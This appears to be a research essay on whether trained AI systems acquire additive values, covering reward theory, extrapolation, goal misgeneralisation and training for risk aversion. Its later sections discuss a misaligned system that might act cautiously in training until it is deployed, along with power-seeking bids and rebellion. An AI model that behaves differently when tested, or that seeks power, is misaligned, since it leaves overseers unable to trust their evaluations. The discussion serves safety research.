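Some views remain non-additive in a large universe because they limit the value of the difference humanity makes, rather than the value of the universe. On these views, distant galaxies don't affect how much our next galaxy is worth. If the limit is low enough, a good society in one solar system might achieve more than half of what is possible, however much value exists elsewhere.

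Their drawback is that they sometimes favour acts that are worse for the world. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) define the difference you make as how much better the outcome is if you act than if you do nothing. In one of their examples, a fair coin is tossed, and if you do nothing, the world will contain 10 units of value after heads and 0 after tails.

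| | World after heads | World after tails | Difference you make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 or 20 + x |

A gives the world an even chance of 20 or 10, and B gives it an even chance of 20 + x or 10. So B is better for the world whenever x is positive. But suppose we give a difference of d a score of d/(d + 10) and maximise the expected score. A then scores 0.5, and B scores less than 0.5 even if x is a trillion.

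People who each act on such preferences can also produce a worse outcome together. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives at a small cost or take a costless gamble that saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed, so if both donors gamble, they save four lives. But if each is cautious about the risk of personally making no difference, and the cost is small enough, both choose the safe option. They then save the same number of lives but incur the cost twice. Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences can't be purely benevolent, though they allow that a wish to make a difference might be reasonable on other grounds, such as wanting a meaningful life.

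Forethought raises another problem with a low limit, which is that two ways of combining good and bad things both lead to results that are hard to accept. Suppose a good society around one star achieves at least half the limit, and we apply an equal limit to bad things separately. If our civilisation filled all 10²² stars within reach and used one part in 10²² of its resources for something terrible, it would create a solar system's worth of bad things, enough to cancel at least half of the best achievable value. We could instead subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to the result. But then a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by good galaxies elsewhere, would become a mostly great future if we added one happy solar system.

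### Person-affecting views

Neither result covers person-affecting views. Tarsney and Thomas describe a population only by how many individuals have each level of welfare, not by who they are, and they leave person-affecting views for future work. Forethought considers only views that rank all prospects consistently with expected utility theory, which excludes many person-affecting views because their ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available.

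The view that counts only people who exist whichever option we choose remains non-additive however large the background population is. In the case of Ann and Bea, adding a third option reversed this view's ranking of Share and Keep. A trillion people elsewhere whom the choice doesn't affect would exist either way, so they would add the same amount to both scores and the reversal would remain. The failure of additivity comes from people like Bea, whose existence depends on the choice.

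## Does training by reward build in a sum over time?

AI systems don't acquire their values by reading population ethics. Many of them learn through reinforcement learning, a method of training that measures success by a sum. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and then faces a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected *return*, which is

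r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. If γ is 0.99, a delay of a hundred steps reduces a reward's weight to about 37%. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step then has a return of at most 100, and about half of that maximum comes from the first 69 steps. So discounting gives the sum an upper limit, as long as the reward per step is also limited.

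The return adds rewards over moments, not over regions or people. If each year's reward were the total welfare of two colonies minus half the difference between their welfare, the return would be a sum over years but not over colonies. The return also has the problem Broome found with adding over moments, because it does not account for how long each person lives unless the reward depends on people's ages.

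### Which goals can be written as a sum of rewards?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of some reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

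Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms for expected utility. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change their order. These axioms give each whole history a utility, but they don't divide that utility between moments.

The fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, does that. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to change by a factor γ(t), which depends on t but not on A or B:

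u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

If γ(t) is 1, we can state the axiom with a coin toss. Getting "t, then A" on heads and B on tails must be exactly as good as getting "t, then B" on heads and A on tails. The step t has the same chance of happening in both gambles, so it shouldn't matter which history it delays.

The sum follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

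u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Applying this to each step of A in turn produces the return. The converse also holds, so a goal has this form only if it satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues provide a version of the proof for Lean, a proof checker.

If γ(t) can be any positive number, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to the simpler condition that whenever A is better than B, A is still better after any beginning the two share. This is separability between the past and the future, for gambles as well as certain outcomes. It resembles the principle behind the Egyptology objection, applied to an agent's own history.

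The result may still not be additive, because γ(t) can depend on what happens at t, so one moment can change how much all later moments count. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a goal may need such a multiplier as well as a reward, unless it satisfies a further additivity axiom. For example, the exponential formula 1 − exp(−αS) needs both. If a step adds s to the total S, its reward is 1 − exp(−αs) and its multiplier is exp(−αs), so later steps count less the more an agent has already gained. By contrast, the score G/(G + 1) violates the fifth axiom, because past galaxies can change which gamble is better.

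### Tasks that no reward on states can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour instead of axioms. In its setup, Alice has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and has to choose rewards that make Bob do it. The rewards can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. In one version, the task is a set of acceptable policies, and Alice succeeds if all of these earn the highest possible return and every other policy earns less.

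Abel and colleagues prove that she can't always succeed. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Bob should take each action in exactly one state. Suppose he passes through both states whatever he does. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the two actions contribute to his return in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ what they contribute in the second. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

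This task is a small example of a preference for variety. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, Bob should always move in the same direction across a grid, but it can be any direction. That is a preference for uniformity. In both examples, the right action in one place depends on what Bob does elsewhere. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state task violates their fifth axiom, since Bob should prefer the second action after taking the first.

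Tasks that rewards can't express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the tasks, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

### Visiting both A and B

Suppose a robot makes two trips from its dock, each to room A or room B, and its task is to visit both. If the state records only where the robot is, a trip to A earns reward a and a trip to B earns reward b, whichever comes first. Without discounting, visiting both rooms earns a + b, while two trips to A earn 2a and two trips to B earn 2b. Since a + b is halfway between 2a and 2b, visiting both can never be the only best plan.

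We can solve this by letting the state also record which rooms the robot has visited. The reward is then 1 at the moment the robot has first visited both, and 0 otherwise, so the return is 1 for exactly the right plans. The robot needs this record too, because otherwise the dock looks the same to it before each trip.

A *reward machine* is a general tool for adding this kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must collect gold or platinum before it goes to a marketplace. The machine tracks the agent's progress and gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum at the end, and nothing if the agent acts in the wrong order. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such goals, a policy that depends only on the current state can do as well as any other once the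 state includes the memory.

The memory can often be small. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) replaces the discounted sum with other ways of combining rewards, such as their average or range, and computes each of them step by step. The last row of this table applies the same idea to a value discussed earlier.

| Goal | What the state must record |
|---|---|
| Visit both A and B | which of the two the agent has visited |
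| High average | how many rewards so far, and their sum |
| Small gap between best and worst | the highest and lowest so far |
| Variety, with copies worth a tenth | every kind of thing made so far |

With enough memory, any goal that satisfies the four standard axioms can be written as a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can define the reward for each step as the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history.

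Average welfare can be a sum in this sense. Suppose the reward for creating a person is the change in the average welfare of everyone who has ever lived. Creating someone with welfare 5 earns −0.45 if ten people with welfare 10 came before, and +0.45 if ten people with welfare 0 did. The rewards add up, but the past still determines whether creating this person is good, which is the problem raised by the Egyptology objection. So the claim that value is a sum over moments is strong if each moment contains only what is happening then, but it rules out almost nothing if each moment includes a record of the whole past.

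The size of the record is a more useful measure. An additive value needs no record, but a taste for variety may need a very large one. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on its whole history. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences that depend on the full history and studies when a smaller state can replace that history.

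Even with a complete record, rewards can't represent goals that violate the four standard axioms. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 5 units of energy on average. Driving slowly uses 5 units and earns 1. Driving fast earns 3 but uses 8 units, which is over the limit, so slow is better. Now suppose the taxi will stay parked with probability one half whatever we choose. Average energy use falls to 2.5 for slow and 4 for fast, both within the limit, so fast is now better. Mixing each option with the same chance of staying parked has reversed their order, which no sum of rewards can represent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that rewards can't express goals that leave some outcomes incomparable.

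### One score for a whole answer

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes how a language model writes text as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a small piece of text. Every reward is zero until the answer ends, when the model receives a score for the whole answer. With no discounting, the return is therefore a sum in which only the last term can differ from zero.

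Because the state contains the entire text, the score can depend on any relation between its parts. A grader can reward an essay for its balance, or a story for an ending that makes sense of its beginning. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes the more common setup, which treats the whole answer as a single action. Either way, the training signal doesn't favour additive values within an answer. The same is true of a long programming task scored only on whether the finished program works.

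Discounting would make the timing of a reward matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) observes that when the discount factor γ is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300, while a lower γ favours the shorter one. If γ were 0.99999, the long answer would be worth about a twentieth as much as the short one. This preference for shorter answers has little to do with how much future generations matter.

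Training by reward does build in a sum across tasks. It maximises the average score over many prompts, so a good answer to one prompt adds the same amount however well the model does on the others. Like Grill's view, the objective is additive between units and may be holistic within each. But a model answering one prompt usually can't affect its score on another, so it doesn't have to choose between them and can do well without representing the sum.

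The scores often come from people comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual formula, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. It therefore measures how reliably people prefer an answer, which can differ from how much better it is. Suppose 95% of people prefer a plan that saves eleven lives to one that saves ten, and 95% also prefer a plan that saves a thousand to one that saves ten. If these are the only comparisons, both differences in score are about 2.9, whereas values linear in lives saved would make the second difference 990 times as large as the first.

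Comparisons can also make a system add up the wrong things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a learner that assumes people compare single steps by their immediate reward, when they are actually comparing how well things will go afterwards. Suppose a key is useful only because it opens a chest worth 10. People rate having the key 10 higher than not having it, so the learner concludes that having the key is worth 10 in itself. An agent that adds up these learned rewards gets another 10 for every step it holds the key, and may never open the chest.

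### From the reward to the system's values

A reward is a number that the training process uses, and the trained system may not care about it. In a basic form of the training that Han and Hu describe, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Adding 100 to every score would make no difference, because the average would also rise by 100.

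The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained by reward don't generally try to maximise it. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, which may be a concern only with rubbish. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for their genetic success without producing animals that care mainly about it. The essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly, and it allows that some agents might come to value reward.

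There is some evidence that training can push a model toward valuing reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that, in one test environment, a language model gave hints about reward more weight relative to direct instructions as its reinforcement learning went on. But even a model that valued reward might care only about the reward for its current task, rather than a sum over time.

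Agents with different values can also earn the same reward. OpenAI cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that what an agent values can depend on earlier rewards as well as the final one. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, most of them with one target object and then another. Each agent then chose between two objects at a time, including many it had never seen in training. Agents still valued features of their first target after learning to pursue the second. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

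The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. This is evidence that the agents ranked the objects, but not that their values were additive. Each test ended when the agent reached one object, so the tests did not measure whether an agent valued two red crosses twice as much as one.

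Suppose a household robot gets a reward of 1 for each dirty cup it washes and always trains in kitchens with ten dirty cups. It might come to value washed cups, each adding the same amount, or it might come to value a kitchen with nothing dirty in it. Either way, it washes all ten cups and gets a total reward of 10. Only the first value is additive, although the reward was the same sum in both cases. A robot that gets a single score for a clean kitchen could also end up with either value. Robots with these two values may behave alike until they can affect more than ten cups.

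## How do learned values extend when an agent can affect far more?

If a robot has always had ten cups to wash, its training data don't determine what it would do with a million. The same is true of anything an agent learns from small cases and applies to large ones.

### Small cases fit many values

If the number of people never changes, total and average welfare rank all options and gambles the same way, because the total is the average multiplied by a constant. An agent whose training never involved creating people could have learned to value either one, and we might not find out which until it could create people.

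Changing the scale causes a similar problem. Compare two ways of valuing n units of something good:

- n
- 1,000(1 − exp(−n/1,000)).

At 10 units, the first formula gives 10 and the second gives about 9.95, a difference of 0.5%. At a million units, the first gives 1,000,000 and the second gives 1,000.

The two formulas rank certain amounts identically and small gambles almost identically. Given a choice between 5 units for certain and some chance of 10, an agent with the first value gambles when the chance is above 50%, and an agent with the second gambles when it is above 50.125%. If a trainer picked the chance at random, only about one question in 800 would distinguish the two agents, and a few wrong labels would hide the difference. But if the choice is between 1,000 units for certain and an even chance of a million, the first agent scores the gamble 500 times higher than the sure option,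 while the second prefers the sure option by 632 to 500.

Collecting more small cases would hardly help. If training is more likely to produce one of these values, the reason must be something other than the cases, perhaps the network's structure.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, 2020) studied what networks do outside the range of their training data. They mainly considered networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. A function built from these units is made of straight pieces, so it becomes a straight line if you go far enough in any direction.

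Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions of two-layer networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, assuming an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. They found that this usually happens close to the training data. In experiments with less idealised networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, so the networks made large errors there when the correct function was a square, a square root or a cosine.

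Suppose a ReLU network learned the second formula above from cases of up to 10 units and then continued at the curve's slope there. It would value a million units at about 990,000 instead of 1,000. Whether this is a reason to expect linear values depends on where the training data stop. The curve is almost flat by 10,000 units, so a network trained up to that point might continue with a flat line and get the right answer.

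A straight line also doesn't imply additivity, because its slope can differ between directions. An egalitarian might value two colonies at their total welfare minus half the gap between them. If both colonies become twice as well off, the value doubles, so this formula is linear along every direction from the origin even though it isn't a sum of the colonies' separate values. A network's tendency to extrapolate in straight lines therefore favours values that are linear in resources, whether or not they are additive.

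Even a linear rule can extend wrongly if the training cases are too similar. The networks learned linear functions well when their data varied in every direction, but made much larger errors when one input stayed constant throughout training. An agent that has only dealt with a fixed population is in a similar position.

Extrapolation also depends on the type of unit. Xu and colleagues also tried tanh units, whose output levels off as the input grows. With a wide enough range of training data, networks of these units could extrapolate a tanh curve, but they failed to extrapolate other functions.

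### Sums, means and maxima

A network that evaluates many objects at once also needs some way to combine them. *Deep Sets* (2017) describes a design in which one network turns each object s into a list of numbers φ(s), the design adds these lists together, and a second network ρ processes the result:

value = ρ(Σ φ(s)).

Other designs take the mean or the maximum instead of the sum. If every training case contains ten objects, the sum is always ten times the mean, and the second network can correct for that. A design that uses the sum and one that uses the mean can therefore fit the data equally well. But if we present a thousand objects that each score 5, the sum is 5,000 and the mean is 5, so the design that uses the mean gives a thousand of these objects the same value as ten.

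Adding inside the network doesn't make the resulting value additive, because ρ can be any function of the sum. For example, φ could record each person's welfare and the number 1. The sums are then total welfare and the number of people, and ρ can divide one by the other to get the average. According to *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019), every function that ignores the order of the objects can be written this way, as long as the set of possible objects is countable. But some of these functions need a long list of numbers for each object. Computing the maximum without sudden jumps in φ or ρ, for example, requires each list to have at least as many numbers as there are objects.

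Such differences affect how well a network handles unfamiliar cases. Xu and colleagues trained networks to find the largest number of links at any one point in a set of linked points. Networks that took a maximum at the end still worked on unfamiliar cases, while networks that took a sum didn't. Xu and colleagues argue that a network extrapolates well if its design or inputs already supply the nonlinear steps, so that it only has to learn linear ones. If the same holds for values, a network that sums over people would extend total utilitarianism to unfamiliar cases more easily than concern for the worst-off, and a network that takes a minimum would do the reverse.

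### From small networks to language models

These results are only weak evidence about large language models. A language model receives "1,000,000" as a short string of tokens, not as an input 100,000 times larger than 10, so the theorem about large inputs doesn't apply directly. Its training data also includes a great deal of text about millions of lives and billions of dollars. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network can learn useful nonlinear features beyond the range of its labelled examples by training on large amounts of unlabelled data.

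The architecture of language models doesn't clearly favour linear values either. These models gather information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which takes weighted averages. Most rescale their final internal vector to a standard length before producing an output. A reward model built on such a model in the usual way therefore can't give a score above some fixed limit, but a model trained on those scores won't necessarily have bounded values.

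Language models can also do arithmetic in writing, whatever their internal layers would do by default. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. They think newer models behave more consistently because these models more often calculate each option's expected value and choose the highest.

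Language models may come to have linear values through a habit of calculation, applying a rule that is linear in whatever quantity the question mentions and works as well for a billion units as for ten. If so, other training might change the habit. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty makes them more risk-averse.

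### Is one rule everywhere simpler?

Another argument for additive values is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. "Every life counts the same, wherever it is" is a single rule. A value that gives lives less weight once there are enough of them, or ignores everything outside the solar system, seems to need an extra condition.

But a value that levels off can be simple too. The formula 1 − exp(−αn) has only one more constant than a straight line through the origin. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) make this point in *Risk-Averse AIs* about an AI system that cares only about paperclips. Its utility depends only on the number of paperclips, whether it rises in a straight line or levels off, and they consider the version that levels off only slightly more complex.

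A local value may be simpler still. A robot that values a clean kitchen only needs to recognise the state of the room it is in, while a robot that values clean cups wherever they are also needs some way to represent cups it will never see.

How simple a function is for a network also depends on the network's components. A single tanh unit produces a curve that levels off, while a ReLU network needs many straight pieces to approximate one. A language model could express either a linear rule or one that levels off in a short sentence. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody can yet use formal measures of simplicity to predict whether training would favour a cautious or an ambitious system. Simplicity does make some values less likely to be learned, such as one that is linear up to exactly 4,317 lives and flat after that. But it gives little reason to expect a system to sum value rather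 than average it or follow a smooth bounded curve.

### Goals that fit only the training situation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin had learned the wrong goal. An agent could also learn to pursue the right thing but combine amounts of it wrongly.

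A robot that values each washed cup might look for dirty cups next door once its own kitchen is clean, while a robot that values a clean kitchen would stop. The first robot's goal has misgeneralised if the designers wanted a clean kitchen, and the second's has if they wanted as many clean cups as possible. So we can't tell whether to expect additive values just from knowing that goals can misgeneralise.

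More radically, the robot may not have one set of values that it applies everywhere. It might value clean cups in a kitchen and silence in a library, with no view about how many kitchens there should be or how many clean cups an hour of silence is worth. Some writers on AI expect trained agents in general to have context-dependent values like these. If they are right, there may be no single curve to extend, and what an agent would do with a galaxy depends on which of its values that situation activates.

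One argument for this view is that there are far more context-dependent values than fixed ones. If each of four outcomes can score 0, 1 or 2, there are 81 ways to score them. If the scores can differ between two contexts, there are 6,561. But training doesn't pick values at random, and a preference for simple functions would favour scores that stay the same. The same counting would suggest that networks should fail on almost every new input, because most functions that fit the training data are wrong elsewhere. Yet networks often generalise well.

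A better argument is that training rarely requires an agent to trade success in one situation against success in another. An agent can therefore do well in each situation even if its values in different situations are inconsistent with each other.

The evidence so far suggests that models differ in how their learned values extend. Mikaelson and colleagues changed who would receive the payoff, what it consisted of and how realistic the scenario was. Many of the latest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, responded surprisingly little to these changes and treated the scenarios as purely numerical gambles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive to context and more risk-averse, so more capable models don't inevitably converge on one linear rule. However, these gambles were small and explicit, and an agent's values might depend more on context when the options aren't presented as numbers.

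### Coherent agents with limited goals

Inconsistent preferences can be costly. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. A common argument in AI safety is that capable agents will avoid such losses, so they will behave as if they maximise expected utility and therefore try to control as much of the world as they can.

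The last step doesn't follow. The axioms of expected utility require an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other, but they don't restrict what the preferences are about. An agent that maximises the expectation of 1 − exp(−αS) satisfies all four standard axioms, although its utility is bounded. An agent that cares only about whether a piece of code works, or only about obeying the law, can satisfy them too. Chess programs are better than any human at choosing between legal moves, but they don't try to acquire more computers.

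An agent with a limited goal could still have a reason to acquire resources. If it cares only that a particular house stays standing, more money and guards would probably make the house a little safer. But the most the agent can gain is the removal of the remaining risk. If the house is already 99.9% safe, a bid for world power isn't worth a 1% chance of losing the house, even if success would make it perfectly safe. For an agent whose values are linear in resources, the same bid could be worth almost any risk.

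There are also practical reasons to expect ambitious goals. Checking an agent's results is often easier than checking how it got them, so developers may reward results and end up with agents that care more about the state of the world than about their own conduct. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how people will train AI systems and doesn't follow from coherence.

### Training on small gambles

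Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers deliberately choose how an AI system's values extend. They recommend training systems to value their own wealth of w dollars at roughly 1 − exp(−0.01w), which is the earlier exponential formula with α = 0.01. The main purpose is to make a misaligned system accept a modest payment rather than risk a rebellion. Such a system would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it would prefer a guaranteed $40.

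No developer can safely offer an AI system a real chance of world domination during training. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training the system on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and then testing it on prizes of up to $100,000. If it is still cautious, that would be some evidence that it would also be cautious about much larger prizes.

Training data can be more useful here than in the first example. The curve bends at around $100, so prizes of up to $1,000 clearly distinguish it from a straight line. Milder caution would be harder to teach. Thornley and MacAskill also consider an α 10,000 times smaller, which they think would still make it affordable to prevent rebellion. A system with that α is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so gambles below $1,000 would barely distinguish it from a risk-neutral one.

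Even the stronger kind of caution leaves some room for other values. Suppose a system's utility is

1 − exp(−0.01w) + w/1,000,000,000.

For prizes up to $100,000, the last term adds at most 0.0001, so it affects the system's choices only when two options are nearly tied. The system could pass almost any test at that scale. Yet it would give up $1,000 for certain to get an even chance of anything much above $1 billion. More generally, if an agent's utility is a sum of several parts and only one grows without limit, that part will determine the agent's choices when the stakes are high enough, however little it mattered in training. This gives linear values an advantage at large scales even if training doesn't favour them.

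Thornley and MacAskill give several reasons for cautious optimism. Trainers can calculate the right answer to every gamble, and under the exponential formula they don't need to know the system's estimate of its own wealth. Many degrees of caution would be enough, and even a system whose goal was to make paperclips would be safe as long as it was cautious about resources. Caution may also be quick to learn, since in an experiment they cite, training on just 32 examples led GPT-4o to choose cautiously. And because the formula is simple, they hope it will extend far beyond the training data, which would be a reason to avoid complicating it with extra terms like the one above.

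They also argue that this training would change a system's deeper goals. A system will be risk-neutral about dollars if it wants as many paperclips as possible, knows that every dollar buys one more, and acts on that knowledge. To make it cautious, training has to change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. They think the goal is most likely to change, because false beliefs or irrationality would hurt its performance on other tasks. But if values can depend on context, the goal might change only for the small gambles that trainers offer.

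Thornley and MacAskill agree that there is a huge gap between $100,000 and control of the world. They also worry that a system that already had ambitious goals and knew it was in training could choose cautiously until developers deployed it. In that case, we would learn very little from its passing the $100,000 test. They think developers could probably teach caution before a system was capable of this, but admit they can only speculate about how quickly systems learn different goals.

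### How far trained caution has spread

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used hypothetical gambles to test how far caution generalises. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious when the stakes were low, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. These experiments bear more on whether values are linear in resources than on whether they are additive.

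| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked answers | about 70% |

Before training, the model almost always took the gamble, as a risk-neutral agent would. Training made it more cautious across an enormous range of stakes. But a model that makes the safe choice 70% of the time would make it ten times in a row less than 3% of the time, if the choices were independent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trained caution isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

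Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead described the desired character in statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control" and gave these to a copy of the model. They then trained the original model to respond as that copy would, using open-ended situations rather than lists of numerical gambles. This worked well on two Gemma models and less well on two Qwen models. Statements about what the model is like worked better than instructions about what to do.

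The caution also spread strongly to computing time in the Gemma models, and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weaker effect is partly expected, because the descriptions limited the caution to the model's own resources. They also included the exponential formula and an instruction to write out its calculations. So the models may have learned to apply a formula without otherwise caring less about large amounts. Their caution would then extend to any scale as long as they kept using the formula.

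Dhoot and colleagues also removed the menu of options and asked models to divide a budget however they liked. Models trained directly on menus often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget on the gamble, which suggests that some of their caution depended on the form of the question. The larger Gemma model, trained on character descriptions, was instead too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution. In all four models, character training also increased the preference for immediate reward, although nothing in the descriptions called for that.

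## How do people and language models value larger numbers when tested?

If the value of helping birds adds up, helping 200,000 of them is worth a hundred times as much as helping 2,000. People's answers to surveys don't follow this rule. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, at least when they considered each number by itself. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*. A limited budget can explain why someone who would pay $50 to help 2,000 birds wouldn't pay $5,000 to help 200,000, but not why they wouldn't pay even $100.

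### One victim or many

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied *psychic numbing*, a similar pattern in which people's sympathy weakens as the number of people suffering grows. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), sympathy starts to weaken with as few as two people in need. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026) reports that people also donate more to a single identified victim than to a group of identified victims. Donors give more to a family than to the same people presented as separate individuals, apparently because they see the family as a single unit.

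Information about the scale of a disaster can even reduce giving. In one experiment with real donations, people who saw an identified victim together with statistics gave less than people who saw only the victim, and almost as little as people who saw only the statistics.

Donations are an imperfect measure of what people value. Five dollars buys about as much help in a large disaster as in a small one, so someone who cares equally about every life could reasonably give the same to both. But this doesn't explain why people give less to a group than to one of its members. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* mentions another possibility, that people avoid feeling compassion for large numbers of people because it would be too distressing or too expensive. If so, their numbness may not reflect what they value.

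People also attend to proportions. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. This preference weakened when participants reflected.

### Seeing the options together

A number is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of birds, but anyone can see that it is more than 2,000. Psychologists therefore distinguish separate evaluation, in which each person judges one option, from joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side. Joint evaluation lets people use features they can't easily judge in isolation.

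This makes people more likely to rank a larger benefit above a smaller one, but a correct ranking isn't enough to make their values additive. Someone who thinks 200,000 birds are only slightly more important than 2,000 will still choose the 200,000 when both options cost the same.

Averages are also easier to evaluate than totals. If happiness runs from −100 to +100, an average of +90 is obviously excellent, but a total of +9,000,000 could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how many people there are. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this may draw people's attention to averages.

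### Larger or happier populations

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total, recruited online in the United States. In one, 789 people chose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. Both had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overcrowding. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger). The table shows their average answers.

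| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Someone who cared only about average welfare would answer 4 every time, while someone who cared only about total welfare would always prefer the larger happy civilisation and the smaller unhappy one. Participants leaned towards total welfare overall, but they preferred a billion happy people to ten billion.

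Enthusiasm for larger civilisations falls almost as much in the neutral row, where nobody is happy or unhappy, as it does when people are happy. Participants may just dislike very large civilisations, which is a simpler explanation than extra happy people no longer mattering once there are enough of them. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out.

In a second experiment, 825 people compared civilisations with equal total happiness, such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40. They clearly preferred the higher average, with a mean answer of 2.28 on a similar scale. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60. Caviola and colleagues interpret these as preferences for higher averages, but an additive rule could also produce them. For example, if a life at happiness level w is worth w³, intense experiences count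 disproportionately, and adding up the value of each life gives both preferences.

A third experiment is harder to reconcile with additive values. Some participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with one that contained 1,000 such people and 1,000 others who were less happy. They were told that the two groups lived so far apart that they would never meet. Other participants made the same comparison with 1,000 unhappy people at −100 and a second group who were less unhappy. In this table, 1 means that the civilisation with the better average is much better, and 7 means that the civilisation with the better total is much better.

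| Second group | Told to answer quickly | Told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| +90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| +50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| +10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| −90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| −50 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| −10 | 2.27 | 2.46 |

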